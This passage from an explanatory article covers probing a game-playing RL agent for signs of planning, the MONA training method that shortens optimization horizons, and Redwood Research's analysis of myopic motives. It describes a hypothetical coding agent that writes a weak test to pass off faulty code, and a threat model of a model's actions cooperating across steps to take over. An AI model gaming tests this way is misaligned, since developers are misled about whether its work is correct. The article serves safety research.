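The researchers tested the decoders on 1,000 games that the system played against itself. They found evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead, and the decoders could make predictions earlier for versions of the system with more training. In one match against the world champions, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to complete it. In another, they stopped predicting an attack when an enemy player came back to defend the tower.

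The predictions reached much further than the 2.1 seconds of backpropagation, so that setting didn't limit how far ahead the system could predict, but they didn't reach nearly as far as the final discount horizon of 14 minutes. However, the decoders' discounting had a two-minute horizon, which made events much further away harder to detect, so the system could have had longer plans that the decoders didn't detect.

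Predicting an action from the network's internal state doesn't show that the network had planned it. The decoders could also predict some of the enemy's successes, which the agent presumably wasn't trying to bring about. An internal state that records a weak tower and a nearby team might be enough to predict an attack, whether or not the network had already chosen one. Unlike Anthropic's researchers with the planned rhyme, Raiman and colleagues didn't change the internal state to see whether the attack changed too. All the events they studied also took place within a single game, so the results can't show whether the system had any preference about what happened after the game ended.

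### Shortening the horizon on purpose

Some researchers want to limit how far ahead training optimizes, even on long tasks. With a single outcome reward and γ = 1, an action gets credit for helping any later action succeed. Suppose a coding agent writes a weak test at turn 3 and uses it at turn 10 to pass off a faulty program as correct. Training reinforces both actions, although a developer who looked only at turn 3 might not notice anything wrong.

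MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) removes that link. It trains each action on its immediate reward and on an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. It doesn't pass back the rewards that later actions earn, so the agent gets credit for the weak test only if the overseer thinks the test is a good idea. Because the overseer can think far ahead, the agent can still learn useful early steps in a long project.

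In *Fitness-Seekers*, Redwood Research considers what kind of motive this might produce. A model could seek reward for the whole episode or the return on each separate action. Training with a single undiscounted final reward gives every action the same return, so the two motives lead to the same behaviour. MONA gives different actions different returns, so it can favour a model that cares only about the return on its current action.

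Redwood Research suggests that such a model could be as useful as the other kind and less dangerous. After training, developers could set the approval term to zero, and all the actions in a run would again share the goal of a good final result. But a model could hardly take over the world in one action, and doing it over many actions would require those actions to cooperate. Redwood Research takes little comfort from this, because the arguments that such cooperation would be difficult are fragile. The prisoner's dilemma experiments also give reason for caution, because some of those agents learned to cooperate with their future selves even at γ = 0.
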